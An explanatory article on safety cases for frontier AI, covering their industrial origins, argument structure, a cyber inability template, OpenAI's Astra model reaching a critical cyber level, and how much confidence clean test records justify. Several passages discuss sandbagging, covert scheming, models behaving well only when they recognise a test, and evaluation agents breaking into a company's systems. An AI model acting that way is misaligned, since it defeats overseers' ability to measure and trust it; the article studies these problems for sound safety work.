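# Safety cases for frontier AI: what they add to knowledge, and whether they displace the gathering of evidence

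## What a safety case is and why its effect on evidence is disputed

A safety case is an organised argument, together with the evidence behind it, for believing that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft have written safety cases for decades, usually because a regulator or customer required one. Since 2024, governments and AI developers have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. Researchers disagree about whether writing a safety case leads developers to search harder for signs of danger or gives them a reason to stop searching.

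In a safety case, the claim is what the author asserts, the evidence is the data or results used to support it, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them. A hire shop might claim that a stepladder is safe for a decorator of up to 100 kilograms to use indoors. The evidence is a test in which a ladder of the same make held 200 kilograms for an hour. The argument has to establish that a person climbing puts more load on the rungs than a person standing still but less than twice as much, that the hired ladder is no more worn than the tested one, and that the floor is level. Any of these could be false, and no one could tell from the test result alone.

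A safety case needs both evidence and an argument explaining how that evidence bears on safety, according to Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*. Kelly, an engineer who had reviewed a number of industrial safety cases, found that authors often neglected the argument. They would supply hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how small failures combine into an accident) without explaining what these showed about safety. Kelly warned that a document with "Safety Case" on the cover may not amount to one. The setting also matters, because almost anything, even a house-brick in Kelly's example, is dangerous in the wrong use.

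*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that an AI system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. A collection of relevant information does not meet that standard, and neither does a checklist of good practices the developer followed, because the case has to be about the outcome. Typically the developer writes the case, someone else inside or outside the company reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead.

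### Who has to prove what

Safety cases belong to a style of regulation that differs from prescriptive regulation. Under prescriptive regulation, the authorities tell a company which designs, tests or procedures to use, and the company only has to show that it complied. Kelly observes that such rules already contain a third party's argument that anyone who meets the requirements will be safe to some degree. If the regulator's reasoning is bad, a company can obey every rule and still run a dangerous plant.

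Goal-based regulation moves that burden. The regulator sets a safety goal, and the company must show that it has met the goal, using whatever argument and evidence suit its system. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed the practice in six British industries. They traced the shift to complaints that prescriptive rules encouraged bureaucratic safety management, in which people might not properly understand the risks, and held back industries that depend on new technology. The second complaint explains much of the appeal for AI, where nobody yet knows which detailed rules would be right. But this freedom makes cases harder to review, because checking an unfamiliar argument takes more skill than checking compliance. Sujan and colleagues found that many sectors had only vague criteria for accepting a case, and that regulators were often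 short of qualified staff.

Some risk remains even when all the protective measures are in place, and a safety case's author defends this residual risk as small enough to accept. British safety law requires it to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test goes back to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. According to Sujan and colleagues, the case established that an operator must reduce a risk unless the sacrifice, in money or effort, would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

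The word "grossly" makes the test favour safety. Suppose that a guard costs £1.2 million and would prevent harm worth £1 million. It fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would probably still have to fit it, since the cost exceeds the benefit by only a fifth. The rule applies to a middle band of risks. Risks above the band are so serious that the operator may not run the system at all, and risks below it are too small to need further action. Society tolerates a risk within the band only if reducing it further is impracticable or the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The results have been disputed. British Rail calculated that automatic train protection across the network would cost far more than it was worth, and the decision not to install it drew heavy criticism, partly from people who believe that no one should accept a preventable accident on grounds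 of cost.

### From reactors to AI models

The practice of producing safety cases began after a 1957 fire in a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in the north of England. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces both the UK's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to that accident. The 1959 Act, which Parliament revised in 1965, introduced licensing and with it the duty to produce a safety case.

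Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988. In Kelly's reading, operators had safety standards but had failed to demonstrate that they had thought about safety systematically. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended safety cases, primarily to assure the company itself that it had taken a thorough approach and secondarily to satisfy the regulator. A case written only to win approval therefore fails at its main purpose, even if the regulator approves it.

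Safety case regulations for the railways arrived in 1994. The King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988 had already changed how the industry assessed risk. Privatisation also mattered, because it divided one railway among many companies, and the company in charge of the track now had to review and approve the train operators' safety cases. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of procurement in 1996, when it revised Defence Standard 00-56. A later version of that standard contains the definition that writers on AI quote most often, which requires the evidence to add up to "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case".

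The idea reached frontier AI in 2024. That March, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set out in *Safety Cases* how a developer might justify releasing an advanced system, and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. The developer could argue that the system lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would prevent one, that it would behave well despite having the ability, or, for very powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, then worked out how companies and regulators could use such cases. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a programme of safety case "sketches" for models more advanced than any that existed. AISI acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full case for such models, and intended the sketches to map the evidence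 and research that were still missing.

These early papers adopted the form of the argument but had no agreed figure for tolerable risk, so they used illustrative ones. Clymer and colleagues suggested keeping the probability of catastrophe during a period of deployment below, for example, one in a thousand. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the risk of an event that kills a thousand or more people becomes unacceptable at one in ten million per year. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but they are four orders of magnitude apart, and "safe enough" has little meaning until someone chooses a threshold.

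Specialists in the older industries have questioned how much of the original practice carried over to AI. Engineers in those industries start a "through-life" safety case at the design stage and revise it until the system is retired. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that the AI literature mostly treats the case as a justification for a finished model just before release. It contrasts this with aerospace, where a system is safe to deploy because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in tests.

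By late 2026 the largest developers had taken different approaches to safety cases. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that any frontier reinforcement learning run should need structured safety documentation to continue, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Anthropic had rewritten its own policy around risk reports in February, but still recommended that the industry as a whole make strong arguments for safety.

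### Safety cases and the documents that resemble them

A single test result shows how these documents differ. Suppose a developer uses a set of laboratory problems to gauge whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the model fails most of them. In a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests, the developer can report the score and say nothing more about it.

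In a risk report, the developer has to interpret the score. The report sets out the evidence for and against danger and describes the level of risk, but its author does not have to conclude that the system is safe. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), such a report covers how a model's capabilities, the ways it might cause harm and the safeguards against them relate to one another, and gives the company's reasoning on whether the benefits justify the risk. The developer in the example could write that the score is reassuring, that its testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, and that the remaining risk is low but uncertain.

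In a safety case, the developer would have to resolve the issue in that last sentence. It must defend the conclusion that the risk is acceptable, so it has to show that its testers did draw out the model's abilities, and that a model that fails these problems could not help with a weapon in some other way. If it cannot show both, it may have an excellent risk report, but it does not have a safety case.

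A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It covers all the developer's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer whose safety case relies on having followed its own framework must also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

### How argument could displace evidence

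A rule could require a developer either to argue that its model is safe before releasing it or to publish whatever evidence it has found for and against the model's safety. The dispute is over which requirement would leave the developer knowing more about the model's dangers. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt holds that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety cases could have such effects in at least three ways, any of which could occur without the others.

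Selective search means looking mainly for evidence that supports a conclusion already chosen. For example, a shop that hires out ladders might test its new ones but not its worn ones. Every result it reports is genuine, and the bias comes entirely from leaving the worn ladders untested.

Early stopping means ending tests once there is enough evidence to complete the argument. The shop may have picked its ladders fairly, including worn ones, but its argument calls for ten successes. The tenth ladder holds, so the shop never tests the eleventh, which has a cracked hinge. Bowen and colleagues, other critics from AI research, have this in mind when they write that after one compelling case "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues dispute this reading of British defence practice.

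Diverted effort is time spent writing the safety case that would otherwise go to testing the system or making it safer. It can happen without any bias, as when a shop's only engineer spends the month on the report. Sujan and colleagues record this worry in the petrochemical industry, where the documents often run to several hundred pages and may draw attention away from the daily running of the plant. Haddon-Cave (2017), a judge who had investigated the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft, recalled that its outsourced safety case had produced "a large amount of paper".

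The distinction matters because the symptoms and remedies differ. Selective search would leave whole kinds of test missing from the record, early stopping would appear as a drop in testing once the draft was complete, and diverted effort would show up in the staff's timesheets. An outside reviewer told to look for counter-evidence might correct selective search, but would not give the engineer back the lost month, and might take up another week by asking for written replies.

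The rival hypothesis is that writing a safety case causes a developer to gather more evidence. The developer has to list everything that must be true for the claim to hold, and will find that some items on the list have no evidence behind them. When the shop writes "no more worn than the one in the test", it may notice that it has never tested a worn ladder, and go back to the van. Buhl and colleagues expect the same of AI developers, whose frameworks often rest on unstated assumptions, for instance that a model below a certain level of capability poses no unacceptable risk. AISI goes further and wants the case itself to include a search for danger, using red teams (people whose job is to break the safeguards) and attempts to argue that the system is unsafe.

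Both effects could occur in one project. A list of assumptions exposes gaps only in the areas its author thought of, so the shop might carefully test load, wear and flooring but never consider that a child might climb up behind the decorator. Which effect is stronger could also depend on when the author starts. Kelly, like Feakins and colleagues, insists that the work begin alongside the design. At that stage, filling a gap requires only another test, but in the week before release it may also mean delaying the release.

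## How an argument connects test results to a claim of safety

If a developer's new model fails most of a set of hacking exercises, the developer may conclude that no one could do much damage with it. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, which developers have often left unstated. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets them out in an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. The template concerns cyberattacks and a hypothetical model, so a real developer would have to fill in the results.

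The assumptions are necessary because a test shows only the least that a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its test results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", since better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more. An inability argument requires an upper bound, so the developer has to reason from the lower bound to an upper one.

### From the top claim to a particular attacker

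The top claim in a full safety case would be that the model poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. A developer would split this into separate claims about cyberattacks, about biological and other weapons, and about loss of human control over the model. It would then have to show that the list leaves out no major danger and that risks which are acceptable individually are also acceptable together. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to rely on outside assessors, including governments, for this. They also state the top claim in words rather than numbers, because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical risk threshold.

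The template starts one level down, with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It divides attacks into conventional ones, which use techniques security experts already know, and novel ones, which would use methods nobody has seen. The division needs no evidence, since every attack is one or the other. A developer can list conventional attacks and test for them, but it has to rely on watching for novel ones after release, because it cannot test for an attack no one has thought of.

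For conventional attacks, the developer describes specific ways harm could occur, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", perhaps a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The method is finding and exploiting software flaws, and the target is critical national infrastructure, such as the power or water supply. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

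There are too many combinations to test them all, so Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest, meaning those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This is a reasonable inference about people, who usually learn simple attacks before difficult ones, but a model might not acquire skills in the same order. The developer therefore needs evidence that it chose the right combinations, such as published research on threats or a review by outside experts. Even the experts may not know every method of attack, because governments keep some secret.

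### Exercises that stand in for an attack

The developer cannot test the claim by letting an amateur attack a real power station, so it uses proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that any model with the dangerous ability should be able to do. If the model fails them, it should be unable to help with the real attack. Goemans and colleagues choose "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. These are easy to mark, because the solver either finds the string or does not. One set covers discovering flaws and another exploiting them.

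Suppose the model solves 8 of 40 discovery exercises. That would be reassuring if apprentices typically solve 25, but alarming if they solve 9. The safety case therefore needs a baseline, ideally from an experiment in which people at each level attempt the exercises with only internet search to help them. Such experiments have limits, since volunteers may be less determined than real criminals.

The developer also has to show that the exercises predict success in real attacks. It could compare the steps in each exercise with the steps an attacker would take, or ask experts to judge how similar they are. Goemans and colleagues warn that a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly on, and that a total score may hide how separate skills combine. They suggest that someone outside the company check the choice of tasks.

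OpenAI's tests of its Astra model show how a score can misrepresent the ability it is supposed to measure. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material before. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw described, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control of the program. Memory may have made the model look more capable here than it was. An inability argument is more vulnerable to the opposite error, in which a test makes a model look less capable than it is.

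### Whether the testers saw everything the model can do

A model can attempt the exercises alone, with hints from a human tester, or as an assistant to a human who does the work. Each arrangement tests a different route to harm. Experiments with human volunteers show whether the model makes a novice more effective, but they are expensive, and they could miss what happens when a technically skilled attacker builds an automated agent around the model. The developer has to explain why its chosen arrangements are enough to assess the risk from the attacker it has in mind, and an independent reviewer should check the results for mistakes.

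Even if the score is accurate, the exercises are good and the threshold is right, the model may be able to do more than it did in the tests. Goemans and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. The testers may not have tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

How hard the testers must try depends on the attacker. If the attacker is an amateur with $1,000, modest effort may be enough. If it is a well-funded state, the testers would have to use the best techniques known. These include refining the prompts, giving the model tools such as a web browser, building software that lets it work through a task in many steps, and fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of success). The testers should stop only when no known technique would predictably improve the model's performance by a large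 amount. The developer can support the claim that they reached this point with a written record of the work and transcripts that an outsider has reviewed.

Some reasons for doubt would remain even after a thorough effort. Other companies may not publish their best techniques, and a state may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. Safety engineers call such a reason a defeater, because it could defeat a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Goemans and colleagues address both by setting the thresholds low, so that a moderate gain in capability in the real world would not make the model dangerous. Clymer and colleagues call a model's distance from danger its "margin of safety" and suggest measuring it with easier versions of the same tasks. A model that also fails the easier versions is further from danger than one that fails only the hardest.

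A model that refuses to answer test questions can score as if it didn't know the answers. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that people normally pick up in a laboratory. Astra scored 63%, well below the expert baseline of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions, as its safety training had taught it to. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The adjusted score probably overstates the model's knowledge, but it is still the right one to use in an inability argument, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals.

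In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that existing models could sandbag. Their main protection was fine-tuning, because they reasoned that a model would struggle to keep hiding an ability while its developer trained it on correct solutions. Clymer and colleagues explain that fine-tuning could fail if the training examples were too few or too similar, or if the model could do the task by a method that none of the examples contained. By September 2026, the assumption that models were very unlikely to be able to sandbag needed a much stronger defence, because OpenAI had instructed Astra to underperform covertly and concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

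### Two ways of writing the argument down

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram to show which statements support which. Goemans and colleagues use the Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) notation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as a rule that leads from what we know or assume to the claim.

The template relies mainly on two such rules. Decomposition breaks a claim into parts, as when the developer divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, as when exercises stand in for attacks. Each step also has a side-claim, which states what must be true for the step to work. In words, a fragment of the template might read:

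- Claim: the model is poor at finding flaws in real software.
- Argument, by substitution: a model that does badly on the discovery exercises would also do badly at the real task.
- Side-claim: the exercises and the test conditions are representative of real attacks.
- Sub-claim: the model scored below the apprentice threshold on the discovery exercises.
- Evidence: the test results and an independent reviewer's report on them.

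Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six elements. A goal is a claim, a strategy is the reasoning that breaks it down, and a solution is a reference to evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications have symbols of their own. The same fragment in GSN might read:

- Goal: the model is poor at finding flaws in real software.
- Context: the attacker is a technical non-expert with $1,000 and several weeks.
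- Strategy: argue from the model's performance on capture-the-flag exercises.
- Assumption: the test conditions match those an attacker would have.
- Justification: security experts judged that the exercises resemble the steps of a real attack.
- Sub-goal: the model scored below the apprentice threshold on the discovery exercises.
- Solution: the test report.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is common in high-risk industries. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in GSN. Goemans and colleagues chose Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) because it is simpler for newcomers. The choice matters little, since an author can hide a weak step in either notation by wording it vaguely.

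### A claim without an argument

Feakins and colleagues object that the template itself leaves out an argument. The template includes the claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but supports it only with evidence. That evidence is that the developer monitors the model and the wider threat, has a procedure for revising the safety case if a new danger appears, and can take the model offline quickly in an emergency. They think this misses a core part of the notation's purpose, which is to explain how evidence justifies a claim.

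The objection concerns one claim, and most of the template does name its arguments. Attaching evidence directly to a claim cannot be wrong in general, because every chain of reasoning has to end that way. The sample case that Feakins and colleagues drew up does the same at its lowest level. The problem here is the gap between the evidence, which is a fact about the developer's emergency procedure, and the claim, which is a prediction about attacks that no one has yet imagined.

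To close the gap, the developer would have to argue that its monitors would recognise an unfamiliar kind of attack before it caused serious harm, and that managers would then withdraw a profitable product. Goemans and colleagues note that harm could outpace the monitoring, that companies have strong incentives not to shut a model down, and that monitoring may come too late for a model whose files anyone can download. They leave these defeaters to be answered in a fuller case, so the objection holds. Writing out the missing steps would also have shown that this branch is not really an inability argument, because it depends almost entirely on how well the developer reacts rather than on what the model cannot do.

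### Other grounds for calling a model safe

Inability is the first of four kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues distinguish. They illustrate all four by asking why someone might be confident that a robber, who represents the model, will not steal a diamond.

- Inability: the robber is an infant who cannot walk.
- Control: the robber could steal the diamond but is in jail.
- Trustworthiness: the robber is free but firmly committed to obeying the law.
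- Deference: the diamond's owner takes the word of a security manager, whose part a credible AI adviser would play.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models improve. They rate inability arguments as potentially strong and fairly practical, but doubt that developers can rely on them for long. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities, so inability arguments work best for the least useful models.

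### How the argument expired for Astra

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. OpenAI had treated some of its models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, so it could no longer argue that they were too weak to need safeguards. It could still argue that they had not reached Critical, and it placed Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

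A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. In safety-case terms, the inability argument failed at that point, although no one had yet established that the model had the capability. The developer has the burden of showing that the model lacks the capability, and OpenAI had acknowledged that it could not do so.

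On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra meets the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. Because of the doubts about ExploitBench, OpenAI had built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. While working on it, Astra found and used two other, previously unknown flaws. In separate trials, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks.

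The experts who ran those trials could supervise the model for safety but could not give it ideas. According to the system card, Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to break into the official release. OpenAI also retired its own capture-the-flag test, the kind of exercise the 2024 template relies on, because its models now scored too high for the test to be informative.

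Some evidence leaves room to dispute whether Astra strictly met the threshold. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests of Astra, and a browser and an operating system are fewer than the "many" systems in OpenAI's definition. But this evidence would not have restored the inability argument. For that, OpenAI would have needed positive grounds to believe that a model able to break into two well-defended systems could not do the same to many others.

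OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats that the model is at the Critical level and bases the case for release on safeguards and the model's behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company also restricted the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. OpenAI did not call this a safety case, but its argument had moved from inability towards control and trustworthiness, much as Clymer and colleagues had predicted.

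After the change, the case for safety depended on tests of the safeguards rather than on low scores in hacking exercises. When OpenAI tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, for example, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To support a claim of safety with that figure, the developer also has to explain why real attackers would not find better tricks and what would stop the requests that get through.

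Cyberattacks were the only area where the inability argument no longer held for Astra. In biology, OpenAI still argued that the model was below Critical because it had not crossed the threshold on any of four tests. The margins varied. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 when predicting how well altered virus shells would package, but its best score was 0.45 against 0.75 when predicting which coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary, so the narrower result gives little assurance about the next model.

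Developers who make an inability argument should therefore state when it will no longer hold. Google DeepMind published such an argument in 2025, claiming that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises DeepMind for not specifying what behaviour would invalidate the case. The reviewers argue that this omission matters because some of the abilities that would undermine the case also make a product more useful, so DeepMind would be working to create them.

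### What the structure exposes and what it cannot supply

DeepMind argued that a scheming model would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and aware of its own situation to cause severe harm. Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities, the argument went, so it could not cause severe harm. This conclusion must be true if the premises are, so the reviewers could concentrate on the premises.

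The reviewers found a weak step in DeepMind's argument. DeepMind argued that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm because humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause it, and labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no worked examples, only a short paragraph comparing the model with human employees. As counterexamples, they cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers, and a bad 2012 software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

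Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion minimum for severe harm. The CrowdStrike failure is well above it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Both were accidents, so neither shows that a scheming model would succeed, but they show that one change can pass ordinary checks and cause enormous damage without stealth. Someone who saw only Gemini's low stealth scores would have had no reason to think about CrowdStrike, because they could not have told from the scores that the conclusion depended on a claim about human employees.

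The structure also helps a developer work out what a new finding changes. If researchers showed that capture-the-flag exercises predict real attacks poorly, the developer could find the side-claim that they predict attacks well and follow the lines up to the conclusions that depend on it. Those conclusions would need new support, but the claims about biology would stand. With a folder of unconnected test results, someone would have to reconstruct the reasoning before they could tell which conclusions still held.

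However, a diagram does not show what is missing from it. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about such gaps "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases". Their template includes several claims that a list is complete, such as the claim that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. They assume some of these claims without giving evidence. They also treat each claim as either true or false, although a developer would be more confident in some than in others.

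Every attacker in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template is a human or a group of humans whom the model might assist. The researchers left attacks by a model acting on its own for later research, and in 2024 they called that capability speculative. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer could have completed the whole template without considering that the test itself might be a source of danger.

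## How much confidence a safety case can justify

A reviewer who finds no mistake in a safety case still has to decide how strongly to believe it. The developer can run only a limited number of tests, and any step in its argument may be wrong in a way nobody has noticed. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much each problem matters and which further evidence would help most.

### What a clean test record rules out

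Suppose a developer sends a model 3,000 requests for dangerous help, and the model refuses them all. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model failed once in every 1,000 requests on average, there would be about a 5% chance of 3,000 refusals in a row. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about one in 1,000, which would still allow about 1,000 failures in a million such requests.

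If the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper bound on p of about 3/n. To make the bound ten times lower, the developer needs ten times as many trials, all without a failure.

Clean results are therefore good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much clean results shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts cut the odds by less than a quarter. When the higher rate is below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds. Kaur audited eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several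 orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Running more tests helps where answers are easy to mark. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated how often language models fail on school mathematics problems, using a million samples for each type of problem. On one type, one model failed about 254 times in a million and another model about 614 times, a difference that an ordinary test would miss. Where a model made no mistakes, its true failure rate could still have been about 5 in a million, which is higher than 3/n because the bound uses a stricter confidence level. The researchers also saved effort by sampling more heavily where failures were likely and correcting for this afterwards, which works best when failures cluster.

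A developer can also choose more informative tests. In one of Kaur's examples, a team of testers would break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If that team fails once, the result provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. If the team would break 90% of both kinds, its failure doesn't help tell them apart. Someone has to know these success rates, which is difficult for catastrophic harms because there are few models of either kind to practise on.

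### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

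In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) worked out how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

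Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching software run for some time without failing. They concluded that it has only an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. Such an observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first watch a billion hours without failure. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million hours without failure must have largely believed the software was that reliable before testing it.

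That belief could come from the developer's track record, but a record adds only limited confidence. Under similar assumptions, after n successes in n attempts, the chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer that had released ten safe models would have about a 92% chance of the next one being safe. This estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if the developer built it to do things they could not. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

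AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run many copies of a model at once, often faster than people would use it. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that very high reliability becomes testable when a system receives few inputs in use and testers can supply them much faster. But a popular model receives an enormous number of inputs. Suppose it has a billion conversations a year, and the developer will accept a one-in-ten-million annual chance of catastrophe, the illustrative limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. The chance per conversation must then be below one in 10^16. To show this by testing alone, the developer would need as many conversations without a catastrophe as the model would have in 30 million years of use.

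### When the tests do not resemble use

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. If the 3,000 requests are 30 rewordings each of 100 basic requests, the developer may learn little more than it would from 100 trials. On the second assumption, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) explains that test cases must include all the important inputs in proportion to how often they occur, or the statistics do not apply to the system in use.

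A model's failure rate therefore depends partly on who uses it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) proposes that developers claim reliability only for a stated group of users and a stated service. If testers never observed some part of that group, they cannot fill the gap by giving more weight to the people they did observe. Attackers are an extreme case because they keep changing their requests until one works, so developers can learn very little about them from a low failure rate among ordinary customers.

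A model that can tell when it is being tested creates a worse problem. Suppose it recognises 99% of the 3,000 tests and always behaves well in them. Only 30 trials then give any information about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 10%. The developer would not notice, because it would still have recorded 3,000 trials without a failure. If the model recognised every test, the results would be compatible with any failure rate in use. Adding other kinds of test may not help. Kaur points out that if a model follows one strategy whenever it detects a test, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

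A safety case can show the weakness of relying on test results by including a claim that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The developer then needs separate evidence for that claim, because more of the same tests cannot support it.

### When each claim is probably true

The argument in a safety case also limits how much confidence it can justify, because doubts about its claims accumulate. Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims, each 95% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). If they are related, the chance can range from 50%, when no two claims are ever false together, to 95%, when the only possible error is one that makes them all false.

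Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on part of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. They expanded the branch about novel attacks into a claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. That claim depended on three others: monitoring would detect the attack within a day, staff would revise the safety case within five days, and the company would then withdraw the model within one more day. Each step also had a side-claim, for example, that a drill of the emergency procedure was representative of a real emergency.

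Barrett and colleagues found that a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts to be 95% confident in the conclusion. When they multiplied lower figures, mostly between 60% and 90%, they got only 20% confidence overall. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each part instead, gave zero. This method never overstates confidence, however the parts are related, but it soon becomes useless when there are many doubts.

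These calculations also penalise thoroughness, because every extra claim that is less than certain lowers the result. A developer could therefore raise its score by leaving out an assumption it ought to have stated. Barrett and colleagues note that the method they used, Assurance 2.0, allows assessors to correct for this by adjusting the figures by hand, but the adjustment is subjective.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

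The 60% in the example is the chance that the argument holds, which is different from the chance that the system is safe. A ladder may hold a decorator even if its owner was wrong about the floor. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that separates the two:

P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a developer's safety case concludes that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. A reviewer thinks the argument is 99% likely to be sound, and that if it is unsound, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a million to the reviewer's overall estimate (99% × one in a million), and the case where it is unsound adds one in 10,000 (1% × 1%). The total is about one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument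 is unsound.

The developer could respond in several ways:

| Change | Resulting chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 101 in a million |
| Further tests reduce the risk to one in 100 million if the argument is sound | 100 in a million |
| Evidence reduces the chance that the argument is unsound from 1% to 0.1% | 11 in a million |
| A separate safeguard reduces the risk if the argument is unsound from 1% to 0.1% | 11 in a million |

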